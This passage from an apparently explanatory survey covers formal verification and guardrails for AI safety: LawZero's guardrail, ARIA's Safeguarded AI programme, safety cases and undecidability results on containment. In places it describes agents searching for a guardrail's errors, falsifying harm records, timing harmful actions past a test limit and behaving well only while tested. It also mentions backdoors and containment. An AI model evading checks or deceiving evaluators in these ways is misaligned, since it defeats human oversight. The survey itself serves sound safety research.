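The most practical objection is that companies will choose a stronger system over a safe but weak one. A quantilizer's limit applies to brilliant actions as much as to catastrophic ones. If a human scientist would think of a particular cure once in 100,000 attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer proposes it at most once in 1,000 attempts. *When to use quantilization* replies that doing moderately better than a human demonstrator may be enough for some tasks, but leaves open whether any of those tasks are important.

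A company gives up less with a guardrail because it can keep its strongest agent and lose only the actions the guardrail blocks. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* cites LawZero's blue-chip backers and plans for fast growth as signs of a large market for safe AI. The slot-machine results suggest that the loss from false alarms could still be large, and customers who can switch the guardrail off may do so. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting overcaution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, like the one Cohen and Hutter's agent has, but they have no bound on how many harmless actions the guardrail would block.

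Another objection is that somebody could turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action and feed back the result. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the combined system would pursue the user's goal. LawZero's reply is to restrict what the system can do as well as what it pursues. This works while LawZero controls the system, but not against someone who steals a copy. The predictor's lack of goals protects against it developing its own aims, but preventing misuse requires controlling who can use it and how.

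The third weakness is that real networks can only approximate what the theorems assume. No computer can weigh every plausible theory of the world, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to approximate the weights and to search for cautious theories. The network's errors would matter most when a capable agent looks for them. If the network wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 versions of a dangerous plan has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. This is the same problem as with the quantilizer, except that the errors are in the guardrail's estimate instead of the score. Bengio and colleagues list it as an open problem, along with how to correct conservatively for the network's errors.

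The true theory may also be missing from the set the network can represent. With enough independent data, the weight then moves to the theories that best predict the observations, but these may still be wrong about a rare disaster absent from the data. In that case, the guardrail would approve the action without any sign of a fault, so it isn't fail-safe against this error.

The same thing can happen if the records of harm are wrong. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when somebody records it make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. If an agent falsifies the records, the new data favour the theory about records, which is the wrong one. If α is small enough, both theories very probably stay on the shortlist until the first falsification. The guardrail can then block that step if the correct theory counts tampering as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave to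 future work how to produce the data a guardrail would need to learn what harm is.

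## Proving safety in the outside world: Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

A guardrail like LawZero's has to learn from data which actions cause harm. Supporters of an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI want to write that knowledge down as mathematics that experts can inspect, then prove that an AI system keeps the chance of harm below a stated limit. The proof would cover the system's effects on things like a power grid or a hospital, as well as its outputs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on this idea with £59 million, though the programme has since changed direction.

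### From "the only path" to a framework

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the strongest claim for proof in their 2023 paper "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) summarises the plan. Engineers would start with simple parts, such as sensors, memory chips and processors, and prove from the laws of physics that each part meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine the parts into larger systems, whose proofs would build on those of the parts. The plan includes hardware because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of chips. Ordinary software, written by an AI or extracted from a trained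 network, would replace neural networks in the most important places.

Some of the proposed uses are much more modest than the subtitle suggests. They include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a given area or after a given time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with 15 others, also makes a weaker claim. It accepts that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees, and recommends funding this one alongside testing and interpretability research.

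The framework combines the AI with a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The world model allows a proof to cover the effects of the AI's outputs, which the ACAS Xu proofs could not do.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Level 0 | A level in between | Highest level |
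|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | None | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

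"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 9 the verifier is sound, meaning the true probability of failure never exceeds the bound it gives. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

### The case against relying on tests

The argument for this extra work is that testing an AI can't produce a strong guarantee. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways round its safety rules within a day. A developer could also hide a backdoor (a secret trigger for bad behaviour) that is cryptographically hard to detect. Dalrymple (2024) adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of ARIA's programme, that people build released models into larger programs, creating far more ways to use them than evaluators can try.

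Tests can support an estimate of how often a system fails, but only for the conditions in which they took place. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the estimate would then no longer apply. Capable AI is likely to change its own surroundings in this way. It might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

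Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

These arguments are convincing about tests of the AI, but they don't show that a world model will do better, because people also learn about the world from a limited number of observations. The main advantage of a world model is that it may be simpler to check than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the same to be true in other fields, but accept that only trying it will settle the question.

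### Balancing a power grid

David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's programme, often uses the example of a power grid. Grid operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra power plants running. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) reports that Britain spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand. An AI controller might do this more cheaply. Before anyone relied on it, Dalrymple would turn requirements such as "always keep this many minutes of backup power" into equations and demand a proof that the controller meets them.

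A small imaginary grid shows how the three parts fit together. It has wind turbines, a gas plant and a battery, and each hour an AI decides how much gas power to order.

The specification is that the battery always holds at least 20 megawatt-hours (MWh).

The world model says how the battery's charge s changes in an hour:

s′ = s + g + w − d,

where g is the energy from the gas plant (at most 100 MWh), w is the energy from the wind (at least 10) and d is demand (at most 110). If there is more power than the battery can hold, the operator turns off some of the turbines.

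The verifier considers the worst case, in which the wind delivers only 10 and demand reaches 110. The battery then ends the hour with s + g − 100, so the verifier approves an order only if

s + g ≥ 120.

Suppose the battery holds 50 and the AI orders 60. With typical wind of 25 and demand of 100, the battery would end the hour at 35, which looks fine. In the worst case it would end at 10, so the verifier rejects the order. It would approve an order of 70 or more.

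The AI always has at least one acceptable order, because if the battery holds 20 or more, running the gas plant at full power keeps the charge from falling even in the worst hour. The condition s ≥ 20 is therefore an invariant, and full gas is the fallback, like full braking in the Simplex car. The AI can be any network, because the verifier checks its orders, not its weights.

A real grid has thousands of components, and its voltage and frequency can change within seconds, so a model of it would not fit on half a page. In Dalrymple's plan, AI systems of roughly human ability help experts draft the model and the specification, and people review every change. Another AI searches for the proof, and a small, formally verified program checks it. The controller could be much more capable than people, and Dalrymple would train it to be easier to verify. He calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

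### Where a yearly limit comes from

The proof about the small grid contains no probabilities and holds as long as wind and demand stay within the stated limits. Probability matters because they may one day go outside those limits.

How much risk to accept is a decision for people, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to take part in it. As a precedent, Dalrymple cites nuclear power, where regulators often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. If a regulator adopted that figure for the whole grid and allowed the AI controller a tenth of the risk, the controller's limit would be 1 in 100,000 per year.

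The designers then have to show that the model is good enough to support this number. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A year has 8,760 hours. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100,000, ε can be at most about

0.00001 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹,

or one hour in 876 million. Twenty years of records cover only about 175,000 hours. Even if wind and demand stayed within the limits throughout, and the hours were independent, the records would show with 95% confidence only that ε is below about 1 in 58,000. At that rate, the chance of leaving the limits at some point in a year could be as high as 14%. This is the same problem that Butler and Finelli found with testing software, except that it now concerns the weather and the customers.

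Designers can reduce the problem by choosing wider limits. Some limits need no statistics, since wind power can't fall below zero and a customer can't draw more than the connection will carry. But if the model allowed for no wind and a demand of 150 MWh, the operator would need a gas plant of that size to guarantee the reserve, which would add to the spare capacity that the AI was meant to reduce.

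### How to specify harm

The battery's charge is a number, so the grid's specification was easy to write. Harm in general is much harder to define. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example of what a formula might look like. In words, it requires that

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would not have done so if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

If a storm would have cut off a street anyway, the outage doesn't count against the AI. But comparing the AI with doing nothing can also undercount harm. Once the AI has replaced the grid's old control system, doing nothing would black out the whole city. If the AI then wrongly cuts off a hospital, the formula doesn't count this as harm, because the hospital would also have lost power if the AI had done nothing. Comparing the AI with the old control system would avoid this problem, as long as someone can still say what the old system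 would have done.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe another definition of harm in an appendix. It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation a default utility, which is roughly what people can normally expect. An action does harm if it causes an outcome below the default and some other action would have caused a better one. For example, suppose uninterrupted power has a utility of 0.9, which is also the default, and a one-hour power cut has a utility of 0.7. Cutting off a street for an hour is harmful if the AI could have started a spare plant instead, but not if every alternative was a longer blackout. If someone set the default at 0.6, no one-hour cut would count as harm. They present the definition as a starting point and call its use in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

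Specifications about people also need a model of how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that such a model could be both accurate and understandable, and observe that it would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing the things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works for the grid, where only customers' total demand matters, but not for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a user might react to any answer by doing something fatal. A verifier that had to allow for every reaction would reject every answer.

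### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" is one of the most detailed critiques. Another is "Formal Verification is Overrated", a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the framework paper. Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework and now directs ARIA's programme, replies to critics in "In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI".

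Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, which are only a simplified picture of the world. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature exactly. A proof needs a model that allows everything that can really happen, but it still holds if the model also allows things that can't. She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

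This is a good answer to the claim that a proof needs a perfect model, but it doesn't explain how anyone can know that the model's limits are wide enough, which was the difficulty with the grid's wind and demand. In one of Ammann's own examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on this approximation's error. A safety proof needs a model that never underestimates the danger, whereas a robot can win most of its matches with one that is usually right.

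Dickson also argues that sciences such as biology have nothing close to a complete set of rules for proofs to start from. Omohundro replies that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers' models of fluids and materials are grounded in it. He adds that nobody has to verify every possible system, because designers can choose ones that are easy to verify. His second point is stronger than his first, because deriving the behaviour of a cell from particle physics is far beyond any computer. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that nobody can tell from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

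In a more ambitious reply, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But making such a plan requires much less knowledge than proving a system safe, because the planner needs to know about only one weakness, while a proof has to rule out all of them.

A third difficulty is measurement. Dickson says a proof about the real world would need detailed and complete data about its starting state. Ammann's answer is again to use ranges. If the grid's battery meter reads 50 MWh but could be wrong by 5, the verifier can assume 45 and require 75 MWh of gas instead of 70. This works because the error doesn't grow. In a chaotic system where uncertainty doubles at every step, an error of 1 becomes an error of 1,024 after ten steps, and the range soon includes almost any outcome. Dalrymple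 seems to accept this limit, since his criteria for early applications exclude problems that are highly sensitive to starting conditions, hard to measure or poorly understood. He and Dickson may not disagree much about those problems.

Dickson expects guarantees to last for short periods at best. Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be useful if the system stops or switches to a safe mode whenever they aren't renewed. The small grid supports her point. Its verifier checks only one hour ahead, but because a fallback is always available, the argument extends to any number of hours. The risk that the model is wrong still adds up over those hours.

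To catch errors in the model, Ammann wants a monitor that compares measurements with the model's predictions while the system runs. Suppose the battery holds 20, the gas plant is running at full power, the wind delivers 10, and demand reaches 125, above the assumed maximum of 110. The battery falls to 5, which violates the specification, but the lights are still on and the operator has time to disconnect some factories. Without the reserve, the monitor would have detected the error only as the power failed. Even with the reserve, a fault that spread through the network within seconds would leave no time to react.

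Finally, Ammann and Omohundro both expect AI to greatly reduce the work of modelling and proving. Part of this has already happened, as AlphaProof Code's work on Signal shows. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could criticise specifications and find cases where two candidates differ. But even if an AI can prove a million lines of mathematics in a week, somebody still has to observe the grid to find out whether demand will ever exceed 110 MWh, because the proof can't establish that.

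### Certifying that DNA is harmless

Synthesised DNA is a useful test of the approach, because two very different specifications for it can sound alike.

The specification "This machine never makes a sequence on the list" only requires a program to compare strings of letters, and engineers could verify that program in much the same way as seL4. "This machine never makes anything harmful" requires a model of what each sequence would do in a cell, a body and a population. A machine could meet the first specification and still violate the second by making a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

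Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA screening as a possible application. They would require an AI to show that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit, based on a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. In the spirit of Ammann's reply, a verifier could reject every sequence that nobody has shown to be harmless. This would be sound, but biologists often order new sequences because they don't know what the sequences do, so the verifier might block a lot of ordinary research.

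The same problem arises in software. A program might send a series of normal requests that triggers an undiscovered bug in a stranger's server. To rule this out, the world model would have to include the code of every server the program might contact. Proving that a system can withstand attacks is much easier than proving that it will never damage anything else. A verified list check on a DNA synthesiser would still be worth having, because it would block known pathogens whatever the customer intended, but it wouldn't prove that the machine's products are safe.

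### What became of the £59 million programme

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The plan's three parts were mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. By the end of the programme, a team was supposed to show that a gatekeeper-approved AI could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing.

Dalrymple also wanted competing AI developers to agree to use their most advanced systems only with such guarantees, and he used a simplified model from game theory to study when they would. In his most hopeful scenario, these systems would make the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years. In the meantime, they would provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, enough to make an agreement attractive. He wanted the machine-learning work done in secret because a method that makes an AI obey any specification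 could also make it obey a harmful one.

In June 2025, Dalrymple still expected to award funding that autumn for the design of a secure facility to produce the systems. In November, ARIA abandoned the selection shortly before applications closed. He explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the abilities the specialised team was meant to develop. He had also concluded that ARIA probably would not find a suitable team.

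A new programme thesis followed in May 2026, and Ammann gives two reasons for the change in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to the mathematical tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

Cybersecurity became the first field of application, and ARIA dropped its planned second call for projects on physical systems. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple cites the HACMS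 programme as evidence that verified software can resist attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

Proofs about power grids may still be possible, since ARIA cancelled the second call before any team could attempt a full demonstration. ARIA let its smaller physical projects finish. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Another, described in *ARIA SAGEflex*, is studying how to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, because the leading AI method for this has no safety guarantees and grid operators won't adopt it. Ammann still lists grid balancing as a possible application.

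The change is more informative about the political aim, which ARIA has largely given up. It also moves the work to software, where Dickson's objections are weakest because much of the world model is program code that anyone can read. Dalrymple's practical reason for this choice is that results come faster in information technology. That is probably true, but it also suggests that physical demonstrations would have been slow. Ammann suggests that for subjects such as epidemics and the economy, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is close to Dickson's argument, since a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong.

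### Safety cases

In other industries, a company often has to present a safety case to get permission to operate something dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence can include formal proof, but also test results, maintenance records and expert judgement.

For the small grid, the main claim might be that the AI controller has a less than 10 in a million chance per year of causing a blackout. The argument would divide this claim into parts and add up the risks.

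| What could go wrong | Evidence | Yearly risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts an order that breaks the rule s + g ≥ 120 | Proof | 0 |
| Wind or demand leaves its limits | Records and physical limits | 6 |
| The battery meter is wrong by more than 5 MWh | Calibration tests | 2 |
| The gas plant fails when needed | Drills and maintenance records | 1 |
| Total | | 9 |

The figures are invented, but the method is standard. The chance of at least one of several failures is never more than the sum of their individual chances, even if the failures are related. The proof removes the first risk, provided that the software and hardware work as the proof assumes, but doesn't affect the others. If the only evidence about wind and demand were the twenty years of records, the second row would rise from 6 to about 140,000, and the proof would make almost no difference to the total.

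Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to present safety cases with numbers like these, using tests, theory or both. They also discuss reducing a risk with redundant components, such as a car's laser scanner and its camera. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that the two fail independently.

A regulator who receives a safety case must also be able to check that the proof applies to the system in use. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem, especially when a company wants to keep its system's details secret. The regulator could compare cryptographic fingerprints of the verified and installed controllers, but this wouldn't show whether the local grid matches the model used in the proof.

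AI developers now use the term too. OpenAI's September 2026 post "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" is about training new models. Making a safety case for training is much harder than making one for a finished controller. Training keeps changing the system, so evidence about this week's version may not apply to next week's. There is also no known rule like s + g ≥ 120 that would make a general-purpose model safe. The safety case must therefore rely mainly on tests, monitoring and restrictions on what the model can access. Proofs can still support parts of it, such as the claim that a model can't get out of its sandbox, and ARIA's work on containing AI agents could help provide such proofs.

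## Why no checker can clear every safe program

A safety case leaves the developer to prove that a system is safe. A checker that could take any program and correctly report whether it is safe would be more convenient, but mathematical results from the 1930s and 1950s show that none can exist. Several recent papers apply these results to AI. Some of them draw conclusions that are too broad, because the results don't rule out building a particular program and proving it safe.

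### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. To see why no program can do this correctly in every case, as Turing proved, suppose someone had written one, called `halts`. Then one could also write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop for ever
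    otherwise: stop
```

Here p is the text of a program, and `halts(p, p)` reports whether p stops when its input is its own text. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops for ever if `halts` reports that it will stop, and stops at once if `halts` reports that it won't. Either way `halts` is wrong, so no correct version of it can exist.

We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, and the number of steps is then a certificate. But no procedure can confirm that a program runs for ever in every case where it does. If one existed, we could run it alongside the program and wait for one of the two to finish, which would solve the halting problem.

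In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice published a much more general result. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't. "Never sends an email" is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. A checker can easily find out whether a program contains an instruction for sending email, and if it has neither that instruction nor another way to send email, it is safe in that respect. But a checker that uses this test would also reject a safe program that contains the instruction and never reaches it.

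### Safe only if another program never stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, turned the halting problem into a question about harm. Take any program M and any input w, and write:

```
run M on w, in isolation
do something harmful
```

M can't do harm itself, because it runs in isolation. The second line runs only if M stops, so the combined program is safe exactly when M runs forever. As with Nayebi's altered agents, a checker that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem.

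The same construction proves the stronger result that every sound verifier fails to approve some safe programs, even with unlimited time. Suppose a sound verifier eventually approved every safe program. It would then approve every combined program in which M never stops, and each approval would confirm that M runs for ever. No procedure can confirm this for every M that never stops.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that anyone can read. "Opening the safe" stands for any forbidden operation:

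```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...:
    if n is not the sum of two primes: open the safe
```

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved it, although mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, which covered the even numbers up to about two million, and the safe stayed shut. A similar program built on the false claim that every square is below one million opened the safe at step 1,001.

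### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For each of three rules, Pérez-Acle asks whether such evidence exists for every program that breaks the rule, and for every program that keeps it.

| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
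|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

If the safe opens, the number of steps before it does is evidence of a violation. The combined program above shows why there is no equivalent evidence of compliance.

The confidentiality rule is harder to check because an observer can't always tell whether a report is finished or just slow. Suppose a program publishes a 0 at once if it receives the first memo, but if it receives the second, it runs M and publishes the 0 only if M stops. The two reports differ exactly when M runs for ever, so some leaks can't be confirmed. Compliance can't always be confirmed either, because another program might run M and then publish the secret, and that program complies exactly when M runs for ever.

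For the last rule, suppose a program runs M for n steps when customer number n arrives. If M has stopped by then, the program never answers that customer. Otherwise it answers immediately. If M stops at step 1,000,000, the first 999,999 customers get answers and the rest don't. The program answers everybody exactly when M runs forever, which no checker can always confirm. Violations can't always be confirmed either, because a program that answers only after M has stopped breaks the rule exactly when M runs forever.

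Pérez-Acle proves that all these cases have one cause. For a rule about visible behaviour, checkable evidence exists for every compliant program only if a finite record of the program's actions can show that it complied, and nothing it does later can change that. He therefore advises writing rules of the form "publishes a signed statement before acting" where possible. These rules are easier to check, but often they aren't what people need, because a program can publish its statement and then open the safe.

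He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound verifier does not approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one that the verifier accepts. If such a certificate existed, the verifier would have approved an unsafe program. A sound verifier never does that, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the verifier. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple verifiers, adding fewer than 1,000 characters each time, and none of the verifiers approved the program built for it.

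### Time limits and partial lists

In practice most programs run under a time limit. A gatekeeper can decide whether a program opens the safe within T steps by running it in isolation for T steps. One might hope that a clever checker could reach the answer sooner by reading the code. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program, using this one:

```
run the checker on this program's own text, with time limit T
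if the verdict is "safe": open the safe
otherwise: stop
```

Suppose T is 1,024 and the checker saves time by running programs for only 512 steps. It returns "safe" after 513 steps, and the program opens the safe at step 515. A checker that runs programs for the full 1,024 steps returns its verdict at step 1,025, when the program has no time left to act, so "safe" is correct. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, against programs of this kind, and only the one that ran them for all 1,024 steps was ever right.

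Finite memory has a similar effect. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, and once it repeats a state it loops forever, so a checker can in principle always decide whether it opens the safe. But 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and for some programs a checker that is always right would need a number of steps roughly proportional to that.

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly, though. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the ones the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It needs a checkable set A with

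O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

If O contained every safe program, A would have to equal P, which is impossible for the rule about the safe. But if O contains only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise them by reading two instructions. Linux uses a much larger set of this kind. Its eBPF verifier admits a small program into the kernel only if it can prove the program safe.

### Random programs and hostile ones

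To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any of the 11 lengths.

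The confidentiality test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, however long it ran. The rejected programs publish the same endless sequence whichever memo they receive, but at a speed that depends on the memo, so whenever the test stops, one report is longer than the other.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is rare on ordinary programs and certain on programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. The first claim needs some caution, because he left out the programs whose behaviour he couldn't determine, and random instructions don't resemble what an AI agent writes. An agent that knew the length of the test could easily get past it. On Pérez-Acle's simulated machine, a program that counts down from 1,000 before opening the safe opens it at step 2,003, so a 1,024-step test would approve it.

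### The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca and colleagues use the same reduction to reach a much larger conclusion, that a superintelligence cannot be contained. They define a superintelligence as an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people, and they assume that it can run any program and that its input can be as complicated as the state of the world. It is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They argue that no such strategy exists because no procedure can decide which programs do harm.

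The reduction is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion. It shows that no single procedure works for all programs, and a superintelligence would be one program, or a few. It is also possible to prove things about a system that can run any program. The seL4 kernel runs whatever software people load onto it, and Klein's team still proved that this software can't alter memory without permission. Moon and Varshney's theorem about an agent's permitted actions holds for every sequence of actions a model might choose, so it would also hold for a superintelligent model, to the extent that the boundary is complete.

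The definition of containment also demands too much, because it excludes any strategy that sometimes blocks harmless actions, even one that might keep everyone safe. Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification but dismiss it because it works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas people would want a superintelligence to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may well be right, but their objection concerns how much usefulness people would give up, which computability theory doesn't address.

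They compare containment with the busy beaver problem, which concerns how much a very small computing machine can write before it stops. No procedure solves it for machines of every size, but the case of machines with five states has since been solved. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 of these machines would never stop, but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them, with a proof verified by the proof checker Coq (since renamed Rocq). The collaborators did this without a general method, by finding arguments that fitted the particular machines. They have not been able to do the same for six states, where whether at least one machine stops depends on an unsolved problem similar to the Collatz conjecture.

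Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use billions of programs every day without any guarantee, and that this has worked well enough in practice. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, and it is a good reason to ask for a proof about the particular system.

### An argument from complexity

Hasan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long.

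Hasan represents each decision of an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should satisfy. He proves that for any sound formal system there is a limit beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.

Suppose a system proved, for some string x, that printing x takes a program of more than 1,000,000 bits. A program could go through all the system's proofs in order until it found one of this kind, then print the string in that proof. This program has to contain the system's rules, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number one million, which takes 20. So about 10,020 bits would be enough to print a string that was proved to need more than a million. A sound system can't prove something false, so it can't have proved the statement.

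The proof works, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a certain complexity. The statement can't be proved only because of its second half, K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin had shown in 1974 that a formal system can't prove this for any x when n is large. A verifier only has to prove that x complies. In the example of the car travelling at 20 m/s, the camera's record of the road might contain a billion unpredictable bits. But the verifier can check the braking rule by comparing two numbers, the length of clear road when the monitor let the car continue and the required 42.8 metres.

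Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each decision, but this is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. Some fixed checker would have to accept these proofs, and if no fixed checker could certify complex decisions, the proofs wouldn't help.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of attaching a proof to a program is much older. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University describe a method they named proof-carrying code, which lets an operating-system kernel run code from untrusted sources. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and the author of a program proves that the program obeys it and attaches the proof. The kernel works out what needs proving from the program's instructions, then checks that the attached proof establishes it.

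In one of their examples, the kernel keeps two numbers for each user, a tag and a data word. The policy lets a user's program read both, but lets it write the data word only if the tag isn't zero. A user submits this:

```
read the tag
if the tag is 0: stop
write the data word
```

The kernel starts from the last instruction and works backwards, collecting the conditions under which each step is allowed. Apart from permission to read the tag, the program needs this to be true:

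if the tag isn't 0, the program may write the data word.

The policy contains exactly this condition, so the proof is very short. If an attacker deletes the second line, the condition loses its "if" and becomes "the program may write the data word". The new condition doesn't follow from the policy, and the old proof doesn't match it. The kernel would accept an altered program only if that program still obeyed the policy.

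For this reason Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), calls the method "intrinsically safe". He means that the kernel doesn't need a signature or a trusted author. It must still trust its proof checker, the procedure that works out the conditions to be proved, and the safety policy.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. The kernel took one to three milliseconds to check each proof, then ran the filter with no further checks. Necula reports that these filters were ten times faster than equivalent ones in the usual filter language, which the kernel had to interpret while checking each memory access.

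The filters had no loops, which made the proofs easy to generate automatically. Each loop in a program needs an invariant, and Necula thought finding invariants was the main difficulty. He doubted that his way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped compilers would one day generate the proofs. Language models have since made proofs much easier to produce, at least for code as well specified as the encryption libraries that CryptoProver verified.

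Proof-carrying code doesn't conflict with any of the theorems. It is sound but incomplete, and by Pérez-Acle's result it refuses infinitely many safe programs. Many of these have no practical use, such as a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe when it finds one. The constructions that defeat a checker that must answer correctly about every program don't defeat one that may refuse. A hostile agent can submit any number of them, and the gatekeeper only has to limit the time it spends on each.

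### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose avoiding the halting problem by building only systems that are certain to stop (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025). An ordinary neural network already meets this condition, because each run consists of a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication.

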